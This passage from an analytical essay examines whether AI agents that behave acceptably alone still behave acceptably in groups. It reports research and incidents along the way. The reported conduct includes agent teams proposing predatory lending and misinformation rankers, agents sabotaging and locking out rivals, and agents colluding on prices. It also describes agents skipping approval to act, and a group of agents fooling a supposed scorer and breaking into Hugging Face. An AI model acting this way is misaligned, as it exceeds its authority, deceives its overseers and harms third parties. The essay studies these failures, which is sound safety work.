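or about 0.03 per cent. Over 1,000 steps, the chance of getting everything right rises from practically zero with one such voter to about 74 per cent with three.

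Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, pushed this much further with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. According to Cognizant's own account of the research, *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), leading reasoning models working alone had failed completely beyond eight disks.

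The researchers had each agent work out a single move. The agent received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, several agents answered independently until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. The system also discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), because such replies often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed every move without an error, using OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 mini.

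If p is the chance that one agent gets a move right, and all the wrong agents agree on the same wrong answer, the chance that the right answer wins by a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When p is 99 per cent, a lead of three gives about a 34 per cent chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of four gives about 99 per cent. A lead of five would give about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a billion moves. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, which makes the method affordable. The run needed at least three replies per move, or more than three million, but Meyerson and colleagues estimated that their small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered. Giving each agent several moves would have been much more expensive. The expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per agent,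 because long answers rarely match exactly.

This is an impressive example of composition. A person could check any single move by an agent in seconds, and a correct move from a correct position always gives another correct position, so checking the moves is enough to check the whole.

But the puzzle suits the method unusually well. People supplied the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out, and a short ordinary program could have done the same. Meyerson and colleagues also let agents vote on how to split a problem, which solved every five-digit multiplication in their test and about 95 per cent of the six-digit ones. The result is promising, though multiplication also has a well-known correct way to split it into smaller problems.

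They argue that tiny roles could make AI safer as well as more reliable, because each agent sees little, can affect little and has less opportunity to collude. That is plausible, but the experiment tested only for honest mistakes.

### Mistakes that voters share

Voting works much less well if the voters make the same mistakes. Suppose all three voters share one tenth of their errors. The shared errors occur 0.1 per cent of the time. Each voter also makes independent errors 0.9 per cent of the time, and these produce a wrong majority about another 0.02 per cent of the time. The majority therefore errs about 0.12 per cent of the time, four times as often as before, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly falls from 74 per cent to 29 per cent. Adding voters helps outvote the independent errors but not the shared ones, so even a million voters would complete the job at most 37 per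 cent of the time.

A few moves in the Hanoi experiment came close to this problem. Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. The position listed each peg's disks from bottom to top, but some agents read the first disk in the list as the top one and tried to move disk 13 onto disk 14, which was under smaller disks. The correct answer won, but this move was much harder than most for no apparent reason. Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail.

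In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found a puzzle where this happens. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, the solution takes only 168 moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on some of them. Voting then makes matters worse. By the formula above, if an agent is right 40 per cent of the time, the right answer wins a three-vote lead only 23 per cent of the time. Pushkin and Abbé got further by letting agents plan eight moves ahead and comparing plans that started from neighbouring positions, which helped the agents notice mistakes but required each one to see more of the problem.

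Different models mostly struggled with different moves, which suggests that operators could make errors more independent by mixing models. Results on other tasks are less encouraging. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them.

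Forecasting gives an even stronger result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the predictions of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

A standard formula translates such correlations into a number of independent voters. If n voters' errors have an average correlation r, they are worth about

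n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The three forecasters are then worth about 1.2. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured a correlation of 0.21 among ten AI judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, no panel is worth more than 4.8 independent judges, however large it is. Hossain and colleagues found stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result with nine judges from seven families of models, which carried about as much information as two to two and a half independent votes.

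A group's majority vote is sometimes less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but it was often outvoted. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger ones' and the operators of a real system may not know which model is best.

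These results fit with the Hanoi run if shared misconceptions and random slips are different kinds of error. Voting removes a slip such as a miscopied disk number because the agent will probably get it right next time, but an agent that misunderstands the law will probably misunderstand it again, and so will its copies. Voting is therefore most useful on steps that the instances already know how to do.

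### When people can rely on the parts

Composition needs a full specification, a written statement of everything the whole must do. For the Towers of Hanoi, this takes two sentences. For a country's electricity supply, people would disagree about what to write, and would remember some requirements only after seeing the plan.

The job must also be split so that completing every piece completes it. Mathematicians can prove this for the puzzle, but a transport planner has no proof that usefulness, cost and risk cover everything that matters about a design.

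The reviewers need to know the interfaces, meaning all the ways the parts affect one another. A contract about payment requests doesn't help if the gateway and the ledger also slow each other down by competing for the same memory.

People or reliable tests must be able to check each step as well. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical account of why splitting and voting worked for the million moves, but its model assumes that checks between agents are sound, so it doesn't cover debates in which agents can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

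Finally, the voters' errors have to be mostly independent, and longer jobs require more independence. If all the voters make the same error once in 1,000 steps, it hardly matters in a ten-step job, but it will probably spoil a job of several thousand steps that can't tolerate any mistakes.

The translation of Bun into another programming language probably came close to meeting these conditions, but research strategy is far from meeting them. Operators can make more work meet the conditions by fixing how it is divided and the interfaces between the parts before the instances start, and by blocking any communication outside those interfaces. However, the instances then can't reorganise the job when they find a better way to do it.

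## When acceptable parts add up to a harmful or mistaken whole

In December 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander as it descended towards the planet. Investigators thought the most probable cause was that the legs set off the touchdown sensors when they unfolded, well above the ground, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines. Neither part had broken. Unfolding legs normally jolt the sensors, and the software responded to the signal as its specification required.

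The safety engineer Nancy Leveson uses accidents like this to distinguish reliability from safety. A part is reliable if it keeps meeting its specification. Safety is a property of the whole system in its surroundings and depends on how the parts affect one another. A system can therefore be unsafe even if every part is reliable, or safe even if one part is unreliable, as when a gas valve often jams but always jams shut. Reviewing parts one at a time mostly checks reliability. One reviewer could have approved the lander's legs and another its software, and both would have been right about their own part.

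A defender of Premise 4 can reply that a proper contract would have saved the lander. If the software's reviewer had written down the assumption that the sensors fire only on the ground, the legs' reviewer would have seen that it was false. This is a good reply, but it covers only interactions that somebody thinks to write down. For some properties, even a correct check of each part is not enough.

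### Secrets that leak from secure parts

Computer scientists call a system noninterfering if outsiders who watch its public behaviour can learn nothing about its secret activity. In the 1980s Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two systems that each have a version of this property can produce a system that lacks it.

In a rough version of his example, the bank's fraud and legal departments handle confidential messages, and each publishes whether the total number it sent and received that day was odd or even. Each department sends a random number of messages, so an outsider learns nothing from its announcement about how many it received. A reviewer who studied either department alone would correctly call it secure. Now suppose the two departments send messages only to each other, and the fraud department also receives confidential tips from customers. Both counts include all the messages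 between the departments, but only the fraud department's count includes the tips. If one department announces "odd" and the other "even", everyone knows that the number of tips was odd.

John McLean later explained why ordinary methods of composition miss this. Assume-guarantee reasoning deals with events that must never happen in any single run of a system, such as charging a customer twice, but whether a system leaks a secret depends on all the runs it could have had. An announcement of "odd" is harmless as long as the department might have made it whatever the customers did, and connecting the departments removes some of those possibilities. Engineers who know they need stricter security properties can choose ones that still hold when systems are connected.

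### Understanding that no part has

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, raised a broader objection in 2018 to iterated amplification, in which copies of a modest AI system together answer questions that none could answer alone. He argued that an agent's good intentions only affect what it understands, so if a large group of agents understands something that no member does, the members' good intentions don't affect how the group uses it.

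Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine good people who each operate one small element of a computer by hand. If the computer were running a harmful program, their goodness would make no difference, because none of them could tell. Permission to break the rules wouldn't help either, since they wouldn't know when to break them. Yudkowsky concluded that "the parts are aligned" is not enough to show that the whole is, and he asked Paul Christiano, who had proposed amplification, what else he was assuming.

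Christiano replied that he had never claimed that aligned parts automatically make an aligned whole. He thought that misalignment comes from particular optimisation processes that push a system towards bad results. He planned to start with weak agents that contain no such process, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing such a process, and repeat. He accepted that aligned agents could together carry out a harmful optimisation that none of them wanted, and that amplification would fail if they did. He thought the disagreement was really about whether difficult thinking can be split into simple pieces, and he hoped to settle it with experiments.

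The objection is weaker against skilled instances than against the agents Yudkowsky had in mind, which were less intelligent than an average person and worked for a single day. He allowed that a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things. An instance as able as a good engineer that works on a project for months can understand much more of its purpose. But operators get the most from a collective by dividing a job too big for any one instance into small parts, and then each instance may know little about the whole.

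### Twelve tempting tasks

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of AI agents behaves as well as a single agent running on the same model. They gave both the same 12 tasks, in which the most profitable solutions tended to be harmful.

In ten of the tasks, the agents worked as a consultancy, in roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern. They emailed one another until a communication director wrote a proposal for the client. Each scenario was based on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company or person, for example over discriminatory lending or cheating on emissions tests. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave the single agent the list of roles and told it to simulate their discussion.

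In the other two tasks, the agents formed a software team. A manager divided the work into tickets, and coding agents completed them and approved one another's code. One program had to recommend 50 news articles that would get as many views as possible, using data in which false articles tended to get more views. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

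A panel of seven AI models from several companies scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and for ethics. The ethics scale came from Claude's constitution, the principles Anthropic publishes for its models, so it measures whether the agents kept to their developer's standards. The software needed no judges because the researchers could run each program on new data and measure either its views and share of false articles or its costs and share of missed sepsis cases.

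With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on average than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics in both settings. In the consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on the seven-point ethics scale. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and the judges gave refusals nearly full marks for ethics. With refusals excluded, the gap was still 2.27 points.

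AI judges might also reward cautious wording, so the researchers had people rate 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them. They told the raters to ignore tone and judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the teams' 0.38, a smaller gap than between the AI judges' averages of 0.85 and 0.42, but still a large one.

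In the loan scenario, a bank asked how to raise its lending profits, and mentioned that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and members of some minorities who kept extending their loans. A single agent refused to target them and suggested fairer loans and financial education. A team proposed finding postcodes where household incomes were below $45,000, selling loans there that customers would refinance after 18 months, and preparing documents to defend the scheme to regulators. The judges gave the single agent 7 for ethics and 2 for business, and the team 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

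### Why the teams did worse

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main causes. The first was that dividing the job left some agents unable to see all of it. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents who only had to search the web or project revenues did their work without considering what it was for. A single agent working alone saw the whole problem and always considered the ethics. People can exploit this weakness deliberately by dividing harmful work into pieces that each look harmless.

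When some agents raised concerns, other agents often ignored their emails and then left them out of later ones. If an agent refused to take part, the others continued without it, so the final proposal rarely contained a refusal. Agents that noticed a problem but wanted to be helpful sometimes added a warning to a harmful plan without removing the harmful part.

In one run of the news task, the team's documentation gave reducing misinformation as a goal, but the ranking code, which a different agent had written, ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. As a result, 88 per cent of the team's recommendations were false, compared with 20 per cent for a single agent, and they attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. The documentation was good and the code ran, so the fault was visible only to someone who compared the two.

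Coding agents in the software teams did have to approve one another's work, but they mostly ran the existing tests and approved the code without checking whether it conflicted with their own. In another run of the news task, an agent asked a colleague to approve a strategy that maximised misinformation. The colleague approved it without mentioning that it had written a more balanced method itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that such review may do harm, because each agent assumes that ethics is another agent's job. Their evidence on this comes from reading transcripts, so it shows how reviews failed but not how much better reviews would have helped.

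### How far the result extends

The size of the gap depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap similar to Opus 4.1's. With Claude Opus 4.5, a newer model that Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, the ethics gap shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy and from 0.15 to 0.01 in the sepsis task, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the news task, both the single agents and the teams behaved better with the newer model, but the teams still trailed by 0.14.

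The two OpenAI models showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics both alone and in a team, and GPT-5 mini followed the email format so poorly that its teams struggled to work at all. OpenAI didn't train either model on Claude's constitution. When the researchers used a scale based on OpenAI's published rules, they found differences in only some scenarios.

Shen and colleagues also varied the consultancy by sampling 90 teams with different sizes, roles and lines of communication. These variations had little effect on the scores, so reorganising the team is unlikely to be enough. Telling more of the agents to ignore ethics did lower the scores.

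Other limits come from the design. The tasks made profit and ethics conflict, so they show what can happen under temptation, not how often it happens in ordinary work. Judges scoring business value had instructions to mark down proposals that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, which partly explains why single agents looked less effective. The human raters were online workers, not experts in ethics, and only one person rated each proposal.

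The study is good evidence against the simplest version of Premise 4, in which a model that passes its tests alone needs no further test in a team. It is weaker evidence that collectives can't be evaluated at all, because anyone who read the loan proposal could see what was wrong with it, and the online workers did. Reading the final product is an easy way to catch such problems when the product is a few pages long, but it would not work for the thousands of pages of the electricity plan.

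A less formal experiment shows how a team can go wrong about facts as well as ethics. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes a simulated company whose important customer had suffered an outage. Five agents ran operations, finance, customer service, engineering and risk. Finance left the decision that had caused the problem out of its summary, engineering worked from finance's summary, and operations worked from engineering's. By the sixth round, the company's records omitted the cause and wrongly showed that the clock for compensating the customer had stopped. All five agents had received the decisive evidence a round earlier, but none of them corrected the record. A single agent given the same events did not make this mistake. Several other scenarios failed to produce the effect, so the case shows that such drift is possible but not that it is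 common.

### Sound research and a wrong conclusion

A laboratory might use a collective to decide whether its next model is safe, and a mistaken overall conclusion could be very harmful. Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that the collective could make such a mistake even if every agent is trying to help.

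In the plan they consider, which resembles Leike's, people and AI instances combine their research into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, the laboratory deploys the model, which then helps assess the one after it. An error at any stage can therefore let a dangerous model help with the next assessment.

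Combining sound studies can still lead to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that the new model isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, together they give strong evidence. But they may all assume the same theory of how AI models behave, and if that theory is wrong, all ten fail at once.

As an invented example, suppose people think the model is equally likely to be scheming or not before they read the papers. Each paper would certainly give a reassuring result if the model were safe, and would have a 50 per cent chance of doing so if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that a scheming model passes all ten is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand, so after ten reassuring results readers should put the probability of scheming at about 0.1 per cent.

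Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case all ten papers would be reassuring whatever the model was like. The chance that a scheming model passes all ten becomes

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5^10 ≈ 0.101

and the probability of scheming is about 9 per cent, roughly ninety times higher. Another hundred papers based on the same theory would barely lower it. A reviewer who read each paper separately might find nothing wrong with any of them, since each could reasonably mention that it relied on the theory.

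People make this mistake too, and whole fields of science have shared false assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem will be worse for AI research because the instances share weights and training, and because there will be far more studies whose connections nobody has mapped. In most sciences, later experiments expose the error, but a laboratory with a dangerous model might only learn of it after deployment.

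Capping each instance's ability does little about this, because the error lies in how the studies relate to one another. Laboratories could base the assessment on a few key studies, but they would then have to trust whoever chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent regularly design a small number of new studies that capture the findings of the larger body of research, so that people have fewer results to check and combine. They haven't tested this, and their whole case rests on argument alone. Their argument is most convincing where an assessment combines many indirect clues, and has little force where a single test or proof can settle the matter.

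### Agents that would each wait for approval

An agent is corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) proved that a group of corrigible agents is not always corrigible. This matters because corrigibility looks like the safety property that a collective needs most, since it would let people stop a project that had gone wrong.

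They build on *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), in which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a single agent that can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or forbid the action. The agent wants what the person wants but is unsure how valuable the action is. Waiting is useful because the person can block a harmful action, but it has a cost if the person sometimes chooses wrongly. If the agent's belief about the value follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how error-prone the person is, Agrawal and colleagues show that the agent prefers to wait exactly when

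|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent that is very sure of itself, or that has a careless overseer, acts without asking. If σ and β are both 1, the agent asks first when it expects the action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5.

With two agents, the outcome depends on what their actions are worth together. Agrawal and colleagues proved that, for any number of agents, if the joint value is the sum of the separate values, agents that would each wait alone will also wait as a group. The other agents' actions then add the same amount to each of an agent's options, so they can't change which option is best.

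It can fail when the actions affect each other's value. Suppose one of the bank's agents wants to release a new payment service and another wants to release an app that uses it. Each expects its own release to be worth 0.4, so each would wait for approval if it acted alone. But releasing both is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If each agent expects the other to go ahead, it values its own release at 0.55, which is above the limit, so both release without asking and neither is controllable.

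Agrawal and colleagues also give an example in which acting without approval is the only stable outcome. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and running both splits the budget 40 to 60. Each agent values its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48. Alone, either agent would rather wait for approval, because it expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. When both are present, the first agent launches because it worries that the manager may run only the other campaign if it waits. The second agent then does better by launching too. The first agent now expects a loss of 0.10, whereas it would have expected a gain of 0.39 if both had waited.

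The margins in this example are tiny, and the theorem proves that such cases exist without showing how often they arise. The agents choose at the same time, cannot communicate, and each has fixed beliefs that the other knows. Agents that could make reliable promises to wait might avoid the problem. The failure also depends on the agents' uncertainty and on human error. If the agents knew exactly what each action was worth and the person never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as acting.

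Still, the condition under which corrigibility carries over is hard for a collective to meet. The values of separate jobs may simply add up when instances translate unrelated documents, but they rarely do when one instance's design determines whether another's is useful. Operators could instead make it impossible for the agents to act without approval, so that the agents' preferences matter less. This would require a barrier that the agents cannot get around and someone with time to consider each request.

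## Goals and strategies that arise in the group

The bank's two agents together released their products without approval, which neither would have done alone. They had only one decision to make, and each had a clear goal. A larger group that works for months might also adopt goals or plans that nobody gave it. A reviewer who checked whether each instance had done what it was told could then miss what the group was doing.

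### How a group can reach a conclusion its members reject

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. On their account, an agent has beliefs and goals, and acts on its beliefs to achieve its goals. A company can meet this test if it holds an official view of its market, aims to make a profit and opens a branch to do so. List and Pettit think a group's attitudes depend entirely on its members' attitudes and on how the members are organised, but the group's answer to a question may differ from the answer most members would give.

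They show this with the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges. Suppose three judges must decide whether a bank owes a customer compensation. It does if it had a valid contract with her (p) and broke it (q).

| | Valid contract (p) | Bank broke it (q) | Bank owes compensation (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
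| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority holds that the contract was valid, that the bank broke it, and that the bank owes nothing. If each judge settled p and q by tossing a coin, this contradiction would arise in 6 of the 64 possible combinations, or about 9 per cent. List and Pettit also proved that any voting rule that treats all members alike and all questions alike will sometimes leave the group with contradictory or incomplete views.

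A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on p and q and drawing the conclusion from the results. It then orders the bank to pay, although two of the three judges think it should not. If there are three conditions and each judge rejects a different one, every condition passes by two votes to one, and the court orders a payment that all three judges oppose.

A collective could easily make decisions by voting separately on each consideration. Suppose instances vote on whether a bank's new payment service is secure, legal and affordable, and a program releases the service if all three votes pass. The program might release a service that every instance thinks the bank should hold back. Each instance's record would contain honest and consistent votes, because the fault is in the rule that combines them. People can inspect that rule if the operators wrote it, but it is harder to find if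 the instances developed it as they went along. This problem arises only when members disagree, so it is less likely among copies that have all read the same material.

### Different causes of the same behaviour

The discursive dilemma explains how a group can reach a conclusion that no member holds. To have a goal of its own, a group would also have to keep acting on such conclusions. When many agents do the same thing, a group goal is only one possible cause.

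Suppose thirty of the bank's agents each set the fee for one service, and all thirty raise their fees on the same morning. They may have secretly agreed to do this because they share a goal, such as meeting a profit target. In that case, a reviewer can find the plan by reading their messages and reasoning. Or one agent may have raised its fee by mistake and the others copied it, without any of them aiming to raise fees across the bank. The agents may also be copies of one model that reasoned in the same way from the same news, without watching one another.

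An emergent strategy would differ from all of these because no agent would have planned it. The agents might respond to each other's fees until they settled into a pattern that kept fees high, as if the group had planned it. In that pattern, the others would match any fee cut, so the agent that made it would gain nothing.

The cause matters because the remedies differ. Blocking private messages might stop a secret agreement but would do nothing about agents that copy public prices. Using several different models might stop copies from all making the same choice. An emergent strategy might survive both measures, in which case the bank would have to change the rules the agents compete under. Real cases often mix these causes.

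### Following the majority

Imitation is the easiest of these causes to study. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 copies of one model, each supporting one of two opposing opinions. At each step they picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions, and asked which of the two it wanted to support. They used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, on subjects from immigration to whether tea is better than coffee.

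For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion followed the formula

½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h)))

Here m is the balance of opinion in the group, from −1 when everyone holds the second opinion to 1 when everyone holds the first. β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, h is its own leaning towards the first opinion, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69 per cent of the time, so the group drifts that way. But if 95 per cent of the group holds the second opinion, the agent chooses the first only about 6 per cent of the time, and the group stays where it is. At this value of β, an h above about 0.27 would eventually move the group to the first opinion.

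By this test, a group of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck in the opinion they leaned against for more than 60 per cent of the pairs. The figure was about 60 per cent for a Gemini model and 30 per cent for a ChatGPT model. De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion and later removed them. With one pair, 35 such agents converted a group of 50, which kept the new opinion after they were removed. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only while they were present. In some other cases, fewer than one stubborn agent for every ten ordinary ones was enough to convert a group permanently.

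De Marzo and colleagues call a group misaligned if it settles on the opinion its members lean against, whatever the merits of that opinion. Their agents had no memory, gave no reasons, and saw only a list of other agents' choices. An instance that can run a test has better grounds for disagreeing with the others. The study is therefore good evidence that a model's answers when tested alone may not predict a group's answers, but it provides little evidence about whether groups develop goals.

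### The effect of group size

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied how conventions form. They drew random pairs of agents from a population and had each agent choose one of two words. Both agents gained 100 points if they chose the same word and lost 50 if they didn't, and each remembered its last five rounds. The agents had no instruction to make the whole population agree, but nearly every population did. To study very large groups with less computation, the researchers measured the probability that a model would choose each word after every possible history, then ran simulations with those probabilities.

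Groups sometimes exaggerated their members' preferences, sometimes reversed them, and sometimes developed a preference when the members had none. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between the words in one pair, but the chance that a group settled on one particular word was about 60 per cent with three agents, 72 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with a hundred. With a thousand agents, it was practically certain. Llama agents preferred one word of another pair when alone, but groups of six or more usually settled on the other. When the choice was between "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same preferences.

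The number of agents at which the outcome became certain ranged from two to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tested ten instances might therefore see varied behaviour and conclude that no bias existed, even though a population of thousands would make the same choice every time. Flint and colleagues point out that the bias they measured is a gap between individual and group preferences and doesn't directly correspond to misalignment with human values. Agreeing on a word is also very different from agreeing on a plan. But agents working in a laboratory also benefit from matching one another, for example by using the same file formats or shortcuts. Some of those conventions could matter more than a choice of words, and a test on a small group might not predict them.

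### Rivals, price-fixers and a useful forum

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three instances of the same Claude model each had to convert the same program into a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The researchers watched for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model. Instances of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another's work. Some locked the others out of the machine. With Mythos 5, all three agents accepted a truce in 98 per cent of runs, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or did not end.

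No instance was instructed to fight, but the fight can be explained without a group goal, because each instance was pursuing its own task and the tasks were incompatible. Some of the truces are more relevant to group goals. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to hold a contest for the best-performing version. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. In one such run the Rust agent won, and the other two dropped the tasks their users had given them. The group had made and carried out a plan for choosing between its users' wishes. Colleagues might sensibly settle a dispute this way, but none of the users had agreed to it.

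The same researchers placed three to eight agents in a pricing game as sellers with the same costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard economic model of this situation, sellers undercut one another until the price barely exceeds the cost. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

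When the sellers had a private channel, they coordinated secretly, and anyone reading their messages would find the agreement. Without the channel there was no agreement to find, so this version is the closest thing to an emergent strategy in these experiments. Shops often match their rivals' prices, so a reviewer of one agent's record would probably see a seller responding to its market. She would have to compare all the sellers to notice that none of them was competing. Copies of one model might also have each worked out that a price war would hurt them all, in which case this would be an example of identical reasoning.

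Agents that reason identically can cause harm that none of them wants. When Anthropic had agents manage jobs for a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with requests to get their own jobs through. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Groups can also fail to use what their members know. In another experiment, the researchers divided facts among four agents so that the facts they all had favoured the wrong choice and the facts only one agent had favoured the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent that had all the facts was nearly always right.

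However, unplanned strategies can also be useful. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. The agents built their own tools and, without being assigned specialities, began to focus on particular kinds of flaw. Groups of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21 with about a quarter as much computing. About half of the group's finds were in parts of the programs that the independent agents had no instructions to search, and in the parts that both searched, the two methods used about the same amount of computing per flaw. Forbidding every unplanned strategy would therefore rule out some useful ones, so operators need some way to tell these from the harmful ones.

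These were controlled tests by one company on its own models. Huang, Jiang and colleagues studied a broader set of tasks, including competition for resources and group decisions, in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They found that collusion-like coordination and conformity often arose without instruction, and that existing safeguards on single agents could not prevent them.

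### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a group of AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that each require an agent to break into a piece of software by using a particular flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, no model had solved 198 of the tasks, and many of these were probably impossible.

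In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, and OpenAI let them examine its records on its premises for six days. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages there. By 13 July, about 1,200 had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed were among the 198 that no model had solved.

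The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they shared a mistaken belief that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so hundreds of them spent days trying to fool it. OpenAI wasn't running such a check and would have accepted the answers.

The agents organised themselves to solve the problem. One agent took over from the agent that had started the message board and sent about a tenth of all the assignments there during the periods when it was active. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, nine had received work directly or indirectly from this organiser. Some agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little time left and pressed them to volunteer.

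On 11 July the group attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 agents took part, and they gained access to parts of the company's internal systems and private data. Wijk and colleagues found that 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, and that over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their "peers".

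The two reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says the agents attacked to find the solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Either way, the group's goal came from its members, because each agent was trying to get a passing score and developers had trained them all to get good scores.

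The strategy is harder to trace to any one agent. Nobody had planned to attack Hugging Face when the board began. The agent that started the board suggested looking for a way into some restricted data, another agent found one, and a third discovered how to go further. The main organiser had given this little priority and did not play a leading part in the attack. It joined partly because it hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to its own task, and it appears to have lost interest when other agents reported that they were not. The attack combined a shared goal, open coordination among the agents and some imitation, and its overall course fits the definition of an emergent strategy fairly well.

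In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a blog post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson suggests two ways to understand the group's role. Contact with the group may have made each agent behave worse, or the group may itself have been an agent with worse values than its members. The second idea has some support under List and Pettit's test, because the board had shared beliefs, a common project and rules for stopping one another's work, and its projects outlasted individual members. But a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not determine, and the attack faded. The first idea is also enough to explain most of what happened. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which would have made them easier to persuade.

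Anderson also expects such groups to become more ambitious than their members. An agent with a large goal has more reason to recruit others because it needs more help, and its ideas may spread further within the group. Groups with persistent goals are also more likely to survive attempts to shut them down. These arguments are plausible, but as Anderson acknowledges, this group kept to the modest goal of passing a test.

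### The British tests

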